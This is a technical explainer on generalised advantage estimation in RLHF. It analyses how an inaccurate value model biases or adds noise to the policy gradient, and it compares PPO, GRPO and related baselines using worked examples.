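# Generalised advantage estimation with an inaccurate value model: bias, variance and rollout batch size in RLHF

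## How does RLHF turn one score for a response into a signal for each token?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its complete answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Ordinary training on text provides a correct next token for every position, but RLHF provides only a single score for the finished response. The training algorithm has to use that score to determine which of several hundred token probabilities to raise and which to lower.

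RLHF usually adds a second network, the value model or critic, which reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward the finished one will receive. A token gets a positive signal if the prediction rises after it and a negative signal if the prediction falls. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the standard formula for turning these predictions into one number per token. Its parameter λ sets how much that number depends on the critic's predictions and how much on the actual reward. The critic's errors can bias training. Larger batches of responses reduce the noise but require more computation.

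The method became widely known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The InstructGPT models were trained from GPT-3, and human labellers preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

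### One training step

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. One complete sampled response is a rollout. A training step runs in this order:

1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each finished response.
3. The critic predicts a value at every position of every response.
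4. GAE combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for each token.
5. PPO changes the policy's weights, making tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so.
6. The critic's own weights move towards the rewards that actually followed.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) describes four large networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Sampling responses (step 1) takes most of the time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that sampling took more than 95% of total training time in its PPO runs, so the number of responses per step largely determines how long the step takes.

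### The score and the per-token penalty

A learned reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and training adjusted the reward model until the difference between two scores matched the log odds that a labeller would prefer one response to the other. This training depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* set the zero point so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of 0.

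Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. In a cross-validation test in the same paper, they predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training set about 70% of the time. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs where their reward model disagreed most with human annotators, and found that it favoured longer answers containing fabricated facts. An inaccurate critic is a separate problem. The critic is meant to predict the reward model's score for a response, whether or not that score is deserved, so a perfect critic would reproduce a poor reward model's errors exactly.

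For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This variant is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same policy-gradient algorithms work with either kind of score. With a 0-or-1 checker, the critic estimates the probability that an unfinished response will end up right, whereas with a reward model it estimates an expected score on an arbitrary scale.

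Either way the result is a sequence-level reward, one number for the whole response, and implementations attach it to the last token. RLHF normally adds a small charge at every token for departing from the reference model. With $R$ for the sequence-level reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, $s_t$ for the text before token $t$ and $a_t$ for the token itself, the formula in Ivison and colleagues amounts to

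$$r_t = -\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right) \quad (+\,R \text{ at the last token}).$$

Suppose the policy gave a token probability 0.30 and the reference model gave it 0.20. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. But the average penalty over tokens sampled from the policy is never negative. That average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so practitioners call it a KL penalty.

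The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into text that the reward model overrates. Its weight, β, was 0.02 for InstructGPT, while Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 with larger reward models. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical for stable training, although they mention earlier work at Anthropic that used a weight of 0.001 and saw no significant effect. Because the expected penalty at each token is never negative, longer responses tend to receive a larger total penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), which applied the same combination of PPO, GAE and KL penalty to training for reasoning, warns that this could prevent a model from learning to reason at length. According to Lambert, many reasoning set-ups now omit the penalty. Where it is used, the critic must predict the final score minus the sum of the remaining penalties.

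### The policy gradient and the advantage

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where θ stands for the policy's weights. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Using the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

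Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely in its context. In this simplest form, which omits the KL penalty, every token's direction is multiplied by the reward of the entire response. The estimate is correct on average but extremely noisy, because even a harmless opening word's multiplier depends on everything that came after it.

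Two changes reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. First, a token cannot affect earlier rewards, so the multiplier only needs to include rewards from that token onwards. Their sum is called the return $G_t$. Second, we can subtract from the multiplier any baseline that depends on the text so far but not on the token chosen. The next-token probabilities in a given context always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's choices is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The baseline is the same for every choice, so its contribution also averages to zero.

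The best-known baseline is the value function, and the quantity left after subtracting it is the advantage. Their definitions, for a policy π, are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$V^\pi$ is the expected future reward, $Q^\pi$ is the same expectation once the next token is known, and the advantage $A^\pi$ is how much the token changes that expectation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using $A^\pi$ as the multiplier gives almost the lowest possible variance. In text generation, unlike in robotics, the next state is certain once the policy has picked a token, because it is the old text with that token added. So the true advantage is $r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$,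 which is any reward at the token plus the change in expected future reward.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$ exactly for a language model, and the critic is there to approximate it.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Write $V$ for the critic's prediction, and set it to zero once the response has ended. RLHF for language models normally uses no discount: a reward counts the same however many tokens away it is. The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, is then

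$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the critic is correct, δ equals the advantage. Any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ becomes an error in the estimate, because δ uses that prediction in place of the reward that actually followed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this substitution bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping can wait. Adding up $k$ residuals in a row makes the predictions in between cancel:

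$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

This estimate uses $k$ real rewards and only then falls back on the critic. A small $k$ leans on the critic early. A large $k$ lets in the randomness of all the tokens sampled along the way. GAE, as Schulman and colleagues derived it in 2015, avoids picking one $k$ and takes a weighted average of them all, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (between 0 and 1) at each step:

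$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k\,\hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1}.$$

The average collapses to something much simpler. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that reaches at least $l+1$ steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Hence

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

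Code can compute the advantages in one loop from the last token to the first, since each advantage equals the token's own residual plus λ times the next token's advantage. With a discount factor γ, the λ in this sum becomes γλ, and $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$ in the residual.

At λ = 0, the estimate is just the token's own residual, so it depends entirely on the critic's predictions before and after the token. At λ = 1, all the later predictions cancel and the estimate is $G_t - V(s_t)$, the actual return minus a baseline. This gives the right gradient on average whatever the critic predicts, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it includes the noise from everything sampled after token $t$. Lambert gives 0.95 as the common default for language models.

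Schulman and colleagues credited the formula to work from 1998 and 2009, and contributed an analysis of it and experiments on simulated walking robots. They showed that a discount below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas λ below 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. This difference still explains common practice. They also described a TD residual as a reshaped reward, in which the critic moves the final score to the earlier tokens where its prediction changed. λ then shrinks the residuals that still arrive late. With a correct critic, these late residuals average zero, so shrinking them removes only noise.

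### A response of four tokens

Suppose a checker marks a four-token response correct, giving a final reward of 1, with no discount and no KL penalty. Suppose also that the critic is exactly right, and that its values before the four tokens are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The policy then starts with a 50% chance of success. The first token leaves that chance unchanged, the second raises it to 90%, the third leaves it unchanged, and the fourth raises it to 100%.

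| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The row for λ = 0 shows the true advantages. The second token's advantage is 0.4 because it improved the odds by that much. The last token's is the remaining 0.1, and the other two tokens have an advantage of zero.

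At λ = 1, each token receives the final reward minus the value before it. The first token therefore gets 0.5, as much as the second, although it only came before the good choice. This error is random and averages out over many rollouts. Half of all responses that begin with the same token fail, and in those it receives −0.5, so its average credit is zero. After the second token, nine in ten responses succeed, so it receives 0.5 in those and −0.5 in the rest, which averages to its true advantage of 0.4.

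The middle row is close to the bottom one because a factor of 0.95 changes little over four tokens. We can check the second token's figure using the weighted average that defines GAE. Its one-step and two-step estimates are both 0.4, with weights of 0.05 and 0.0475. Estimates of three or more steps reach the end of the response, so they are all 0.5 and share the remaining weight of 0.9025. The total is 0.490. The first token gets 0.95 times that, about 0.466, nearly all of it carried back from the second token.

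Many implementations rescale the advantages before using them. Ivison and colleagues whiten them across the batch, subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. A token's final multiplier then depends slightly on the other responses in the batch.

### Updating the policy and the critic

The policy gradient strictly applies to responses that the current policy has just sampled. Sampling is expensive, though, and PPO is designed to take several optimiser steps on the same responses. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio of its probability now to its probability at sampling time:

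$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The denominator is the policy that produced the batch, and a new batch brings a new one. The reference model in the KL penalty, by contrast, stays frozen. (The loss formula in Ivison and colleagues prints the reference model in this denominator, but PPO itself is defined with the sampling policy.) PPO maximises

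$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the second token in the example had probability 0.10 at sampling time and an advantage of 0.4. Raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.12. Above that, the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage were negative, the objective would be flat below 0.08 instead. Clipping never prevents the token's gradient from correcting a change in the wrong direction. For example, if the advantage is 0.4 and an update for another response lowers the token's probability to 0.07, the minimum in the formula is the unclipped term, so the gradient still favours raising the probability.

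In seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 for PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, where a random policy scores 0. Clipping matters less in RLHF than this difference suggests. Every probability ratio equals 1 on the first optimiser step after sampling, so a run that takes one step per batch never clips, and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common, and some systems use up to sixteen. Clipping limits how far a mistaken advantage can move a token's probability within one batch, but it does not correct an advantage with the wrong sign.

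The critic learns from the same responses. Its loss is usually the squared difference between the prediction $V(s_t)$ and a target. The simplest target is the return $G_t$, but some implementations use the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. With this second target and λ below 1, the critic trains partly on its own later predictions. In the four-token example, the target for the first position would be 1 at λ = 1, about 0.966 at λ = 0.95, and 0.5 at λ = 0.

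Critics commonly start as copies of the reward model. In InstructGPT, the critic and reward model each had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

### The group baseline

The best-known method that does not use a critic is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid the compute and memory a critic needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5,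 so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the method by itself does not separate tokens that affected the reward from tokens that did not. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt provides no learning signal from the reward. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and reward diversity among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is. It also notes that the group baseline and PPO's clipped objective are separate choices, although standard GRPO uses both.

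### Rollout batch, minibatch and responses per prompt

"Batch size" has several meanings in this literature. The rollout batch size, $B$ from here on, is the number of responses that the policy samples before training on them, which equals the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt. (Ivison and colleagues use B for the number of prompts only.) A batch with $B$ = 512 may hold one response to each of 512 prompts or eight responses to each of 64 prompts. Both take about the same compute to sample. The first covers eight times as many prompts, but only the second lets a group baseline compare responses to the same prompt. GRPO's group size is the number of responses per prompt.

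The optimiser minibatch is the part of the rollout batch used for one optimiser step. Its size is measured in single actions in the original PPO, but usually in whole responses in RLHF implementations. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on 32 at a time, so one pass through the batch took four optimiser steps. By default, Ivison and colleagues sampled one response for each of 64 prompts and used a minibatch of 64, so they took one step on each batch of fresh responses.

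They also tried 512 prompts per batch to speed up training, and kept the minibatch at 64. That multiplies $B$ by eight, but each optimiser step still averages over 64 responses, so its gradient is about as noisy as before. From the second of the eight steps onwards, the policy trains on responses generated by a slightly older version of itself.

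## When does a wrong value model bias the gradient, and when does it only add noise?

A larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but does not change its average. More responses can therefore make up for a value model error that only adds noise. If the error shifts the average, the gradient is biased, and PPO keeps moving in a partly wrong direction however many responses each step uses. Schulman and colleagues, who introduced GAE, considered bias the more serious problem because even with unlimited data it can lead training to a policy that is not a local optimum. Whether an error causes bias or only noise depends on λ and on whether the value model misjudges the text before a token or the text after it.

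### The error in one token's advantage

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, $V(s_t) = V^\pi(s_t) + e(t)$. There is no discount, and the prediction after the last token is zero, which is correct, so $e = 0$ there. The TD residual becomes

$$\delta_t = \delta_t^\pi + e(t+1) - e(t),$$

where $\delta_t^\pi$ is the residual from a perfect critic. GAE adds up the residuals with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. The error $e(t+1)$ enters twice, with weight 1 from token $t$'s own residual and weight −λ from the next one, which leaves 1 − λ. In the same way $e(t+2)$ is left with λ(1 − λ). Only $e(t)$ enters once. The critic therefore changes the advantage of token $t$ by

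$$-e(t) + (1-\lambda)\left[e(t+1) + \lambda\, e(t+2) + \lambda^2 e(t+3) + \dots\right].$$

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the discounted version of this formula.

The term $-e(t)$ comes from the critic's error on the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens before token $t$. The prefix is fixed before the policy chooses token $t$, so every candidate token gets the same $-e(t)$. If the critic overrates a prefix by 0.3, every possible next token loses 0.3 of advantage. As with any baseline, this shared shift doesn't change the gradient on average. But a batch contains only a few of the candidates, and the shift's effects on the gradient don't cancel exactly across those few, which adds noise that varies from batch to batch.

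The terms in brackets are the critic's errors on text that already includes token $t$, so they may differ depending on which token the policy samples. If the critic overrates the text after one candidate more than the text after another, the first candidate's advantage estimate is too high relative to the second's every time the policy samples it, and the gradient is biased. The bias therefore depends on how much the error differs between candidates, so even a large error adds no bias if it is the same after every candidate.

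With $L$ tokens left, counting the current one, the weights on the value model's later errors add up to $1 - \lambda^{L-1}$. The remaining weight, $\lambda^{L-1}$, falls on the actual return, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains for finite-length responses. At λ = 0.95, the actual return gets 86% of the weight at the first token of a four-token response, but only 0.6% when 100 tokens remain.

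### Which baselines are safe

Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimator γ-just if it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The γ in "γ-just" is the discount factor. Without discounting, the term means that the estimator doesn't bias the gradient. The condition only constrains the average of a product, so an estimator can be wrong about every token and still satisfy it.

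Schulman and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for an estimator to be γ-just. It must equal $\hat Q_t - b_t$, where $\hat Q_t$ is correct on average given the prefix and the token, and $b_t$ depends only on what came before the token. At λ = 1, the estimator $G_t - V(s_t)$ meets this condition however inaccurate the critic is, because $V(s_t)$ depends only on the past and can serve as $b_t$. When λ is below 1, $\hat Q_t$ includes predictions about later text, so it is generally correct only if those predictions are.

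Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. Their proof correctly removes the baseline $V(s_t)$, but when λ < 1 the remaining multi-step returns still contain the critic's predictions for later positions. The result therefore holds for the baseline at any λ, but for the whole estimator only at λ = 1.

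A baseline may also use information beyond the prefix. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) allow the critic any extra information that is independent of the current token given the prefix. This can include a reference solution, or other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the later tokens of the same response or its reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) applies the same rule when it computes the baseline for one response from a second, independent response.

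GRPO breaks this rule because the group average includes the response's own reward, but this only rescales the advantage. With $K$ responses per prompt, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times what it would be if the average covered only the other responses. For example, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first response's advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 if the average includes its own reward and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 if it doesn't, a ratio of 3/4.

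A critic's weights can also contain information about the future if an implementation trains the critic on a batch and then uses the updated critic to compute advantages for that same batch. In the extreme case, described by Schulman and colleagues, the critic memorises the batch, every TD residual becomes zero and the policy gradient disappears. They therefore updated the policy first. *T1* (2026), which trains language models to work in a computer terminal, updates the critic first but avoids the same problem by using the critic's old predictions for the policy update.

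Another exception occurs when a response hits the length limit and the implementation fills in the missing reward with the critic's prediction. The estimate then contains that prediction even at λ = 1. Su and colleagues' formula has an extra term for this case, which is zero only when the value used at the end of the response is correct.

### The four-token example with a faulty critic

In the earlier example, a checker gave a four-token response a reward of 1, and the true values before its tokens were 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The second token was a good choice, but suppose the critic still predicts 0.5 before the third token instead of 0.9, so $e(3) = -0.4$. Its other predictions are correct.

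| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| λ = 0, correct critic | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| λ = 0, faulty critic | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| λ = 0.95, correct critic | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| λ = 0.95, faulty critic | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.100 |
| λ = 1, correct critic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| λ = 1, faulty critic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

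At λ = 0, the full credit of 0.4 goes to token 3, which did not change the expected reward, instead of token 2, which raised it. At λ = 0.95, token 3 still gains 0.4, but token 2 loses only 0.02.

The more striking change, the gain at token 3, does not bias the gradient at any λ, because it equals $-e(3)$ and any other third token would have received the same 0.4. Over $n$ responses that pass through this prefix, its remaining effect on the gradient shrinks roughly as $0.4/\sqrt{n}$.

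The loss at token 2 is the one that biases the gradient. It equals 0.4(1 − λ), and a different second token would have led to a different prefix, about which the critic might have been right. To put a number on the bias we need to know what the alternatives were. Suppose the policy chose with equal probability between this token and a bad one, after which the chance of success is only 0.1. (The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, as it has to be.) The gradient with respect to the good token's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, is

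$$p(1-p)\left(A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}\right) = \tfrac14\,(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2.$$

Different critics change this average as follows:

| Critic's prediction after the second token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.9 if good, 0.1 if bad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Misses the good token: 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| Cannot tell the two apart: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
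| Too low by 0.1 after both: 0.8 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0, the critic in the third row gives no signal about the second token, and no batch size would recover it. In the last row the two errors are equal, so they do not change the gap between the good and the bad token. At λ = 0.95, even the worst of these critics removes only 5% of the gradient, but only because the response ends two tokens later. In a long response, the critic's predictions for the text that follows carry nearly all the weight, so the amount of signal left depends on how accurate those predictions are.

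Token 1 also loses about 0.019 at λ = 0.95. This biases the gradient only if some first tokens lead to the misjudged prefix more often than others.

### The same error everywhere

The last row of the table might suggest that a uniform error is harmless. It isn't, because the error has to stop when the response does. Suppose the critic is too high by a constant $c$ at every position. Within the response the errors in neighbouring predictions cancel, and every TD residual is correct except the one at the last token, which is too low by $c$. GAE carries that one wrong residual backwards, multiplying it by λ at each step. A token with $L$ tokens remaining, itself included, therefore has an error of

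$$-c\,\lambda^{L-1}.$$

At λ = 1 the advantage error is $-c$ for every token of every response, which is an ordinary baseline error. For λ below 1 it depends on how soon the response ends, which the policy affects. If the critic is too high by $c = 0.1$ and λ = 0.95, the error is −0.1 for a token that ends the response and about −0.008 for a token that leads to 49 more. Stopping is therefore penalised by about 0.09 relative to continuing, regardless of the answer's quality. If the critic is too low instead, stopping is favoured.

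A critic that overestimates value therefore biases the policy towards longer responses, and one that underestimates value biases it towards shorter ones. A critic that lags behind an improving policy would underestimate the value of most prefixes, since it still predicts the rewards of an earlier, weaker policy.

Yuan and colleagues saw responses shorten in this kind of situation when they trained a model on competition mathematics with an automatic checker and λ = 0.95. They had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, and it scored unfinished answers too low, especially near the beginning. They blame the collapse in length on the inflated advantages of the early tokens. The decomposition suggests a somewhat different cause. The inflation is mostly the $-e(t)$ term, which is the same for every candidate token at that position. But the advantage of a token that continues the response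 also includes the critic's low predictions for later positions, while the advantage of the token that ends it does not, so ending looks better than it is.

### Wrong credit with an unbiased gradient

GRPO is a useful extreme case. Its group average estimates the value of the prompt, which for all tokens but the first is usually the wrong value. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, call it a biased estimate and derive a bound on the error. For a reward of 0 or 1,

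$$V^\pi(\text{prompt}) - V^\pi(s_t) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_{k<t}\left(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid s_k)\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid s_k)$ is the probability of ending the response at position $k$. The right-hand side is the probability that the response would have ended before reaching position $t$. The reasoning is that the value of the prompt is made up of rewards from responses that end early and rewards from those that continue, and the early ones cannot contribute more than the chance that they occur. On this account the prompt's value is a good stand-in near the beginning and a worse one later on.

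The bound limits how far the prompt's value can exceed the prefix's value, but not how far it can fall below it. The bound also holds only on average and can fail for a single response, because the proof treats the average value over all prefixes of a given length as the value of one particular prefix. In the four-token example, no response ends before the third token, so the bound after the second token is zero. But the prompt's value is 0.5 and the value after the bad second token is 0.1, a difference of 0.4. The difference is zero when averaged over the good and bad second tokens.

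More importantly, this error in the value does not bias the gradient. The prompt's value is known before the response starts, so using it as the baseline at every position leaves the expected gradient unchanged, no matter how wrong the credit in a single response is.

That may explain an inconclusive experiment in the same paper. Parthasarathi and colleagues added the bound to GRPO's advantages to correct the supposed bias, and they suspect that the bound over-corrects. But the bound depends only on the prefix, so adding it just replaces one baseline with another. Apart from any interaction with clipping, this could change only the noise in the gradient.

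Their main method, GRPO-λ, does bias the gradient. It takes GRPO's advantage $A$ as the TD residual of every token and adds these up with GAE's weights, so a token with $L$ tokens remaining gets

$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{L-1}) = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^L}{1-\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.99 the last token gets $A$ and a token with 200 remaining gets about 87 times as much. The multiplier depends on the length of text not yet written, which no safe baseline may do. And yet it trained better than GRPO on mathematics with a checker. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model over five benchmarks was 45.1% with GRPO-λ and 42.9% with GRPO. The GRPO-λ runs also limited negative advantages to −0.1, so the weights may not deserve all the credit. Still, an unbiased gradient is evidently no guarantee of the best result after a fixed number of steps. (Readers who consult the paper should know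 that its appendix describes λ = 0 as the unbiased end of the scale, which is backwards.)

### When the critic adds more noise than it removes

At λ = 1 a critic cannot bias the gradient, but it can still be worse than having none. It is there to reduce noise, and whether it does so depends on how much there is to predict. *EasyPPO* (2026) splits the variance of the reward for one prompt into two parts:

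$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(R \mid s_t)\right] + \text{Var}\left(V^\pi(s_t)\right).$$

The first part of the variance comes from randomness after position $t$, which no critic can predict. The second comes from differences in true value among the prefixes the policy might have written, and a good critic can remove it. Before the third token of the example, the true value is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the reward's variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from future randomness and 0.16 that a critic could remove.

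The usual measure of success is explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V(s))}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) explains that an EV of 1 means the critic predicts every outcome perfectly, and an EV of 0 means it does no better than predicting the mean. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO to use tools, and its critic's EV rose from 0.52 to 0.79. Even a perfect value function usually has an EV below 1, because it predicts the average outcome and individual outcomes vary around that average. Before the third token of the example, the highest possible EV is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so an EV of 0.6 would be excellent there, though it would be mediocre on a task whose outcomes are settled early.

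Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use EV to decide when to trust the critic. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's error, $P_B$ the spread of the true values, and $N$ the future randomness. With the critic as baseline, the variance of the advantage is $N + P_A$. With the average reward as baseline it is $N + P_B$. Substituting these into the definition gives

$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}.$$

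The denominator is positive, so the critic reduces variance exactly when EV is above zero. This theorem from the paper assumes λ = 1, a single reward at the end, and critic errors unrelated to the randomness still to come. The paper's method, Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO), therefore computes EV for the responses to each prompt and uses the critic if EV is positive, or the average reward otherwise.

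The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters (7 billion for mathematics) and automatic rewards, without a learned reward model. Besides mathematics, the tasks were two grid games played in text, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and a simulated online shop. These are the best validation success rates that each method reached:

| | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
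| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The critic clearly helped on the three multi-turn tasks and made little difference on mathematics. Each validation set had only 32 problems, with 16 attempts per problem, and the figures are the peaks of noisy curves. The large gain on Sokoban is still credible, but the gain of about four points on mathematics is weak evidence that the critic helps there.

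Some of the supporting tests address noise more directly. In roughly the first 150 steps of PPO on Sokoban, EV was low, the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was unstable. Training was faster and steadier when the average reward replaced the critic for the first 50 steps, and also when the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy began to learn. Pan and colleagues also took a finished FrozenLake run and added random noise to every critic prediction. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and collapsed when the noise's standard deviation reached 10, about twenty times the typical value. This noise has the same average whichever token the policy picks, so at λ = 1 it cannot bias the policy gradient. Variance alone can evidently ruin a run if the batch is too small to average it out.

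They also tried switching at EV thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best, in line with the theorem. But the theorem is about the true EV, which EVPO has to estimate from a handful of responses, with no bound on how often the estimate has the wrong sign.

A hard switch also discards information when both baselines are partly right. Pan and colleagues considered a weighted mixture but dropped it because the ideal weight depends on the unknown true values. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this problem with TETHER, a method that picks the mixture that best predicts the rewards received. This works because future randomness adds the same amount to every mixture's squared error, so the mixture that best predicts the rewards is also the closest to the true values.

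A positive EV does not indicate whether the gradient is biased when λ is below 1. The faulty critic that missed the good second token has $P_A = 0.04$ before the third token, and so a seemingly good EV of 0.48, but at λ = 0 it halves the gradient for the second token. EV also does not detect a constant error, because adding $c$ to every prediction changes no variance, and this is the error that distorts the length of responses.

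### A bound on the bias

Su and colleagues turn the decomposition into a limit on the bias of the whole gradient. Once the $-e(t)$ terms cancel, and without discounting, the bias for responses of $H$ tokens is at most

$$G_\pi\left(1 - \lambda^{H-1}\right)\max_s\left|V(s) - V^\pi(s)\right|,$$

where $G_\pi$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for one token and the gradient is averaged over the $H$ positions. The bound is zero at λ = 1 and also when the critic is perfect, as it should be.

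For long responses, the middle factor does little to limit the bias. At λ = 0.95 it is 0.14 for four tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. Even at λ = 0.999 it is 0.63 for a thousand tokens, which is one reason the choice of λ is a separate question for long responses. But the estimate is a worst case, because it uses the largest error anywhere and assumes that errors always work against the right token, whereas errors shared by all the candidate tokens cancel.

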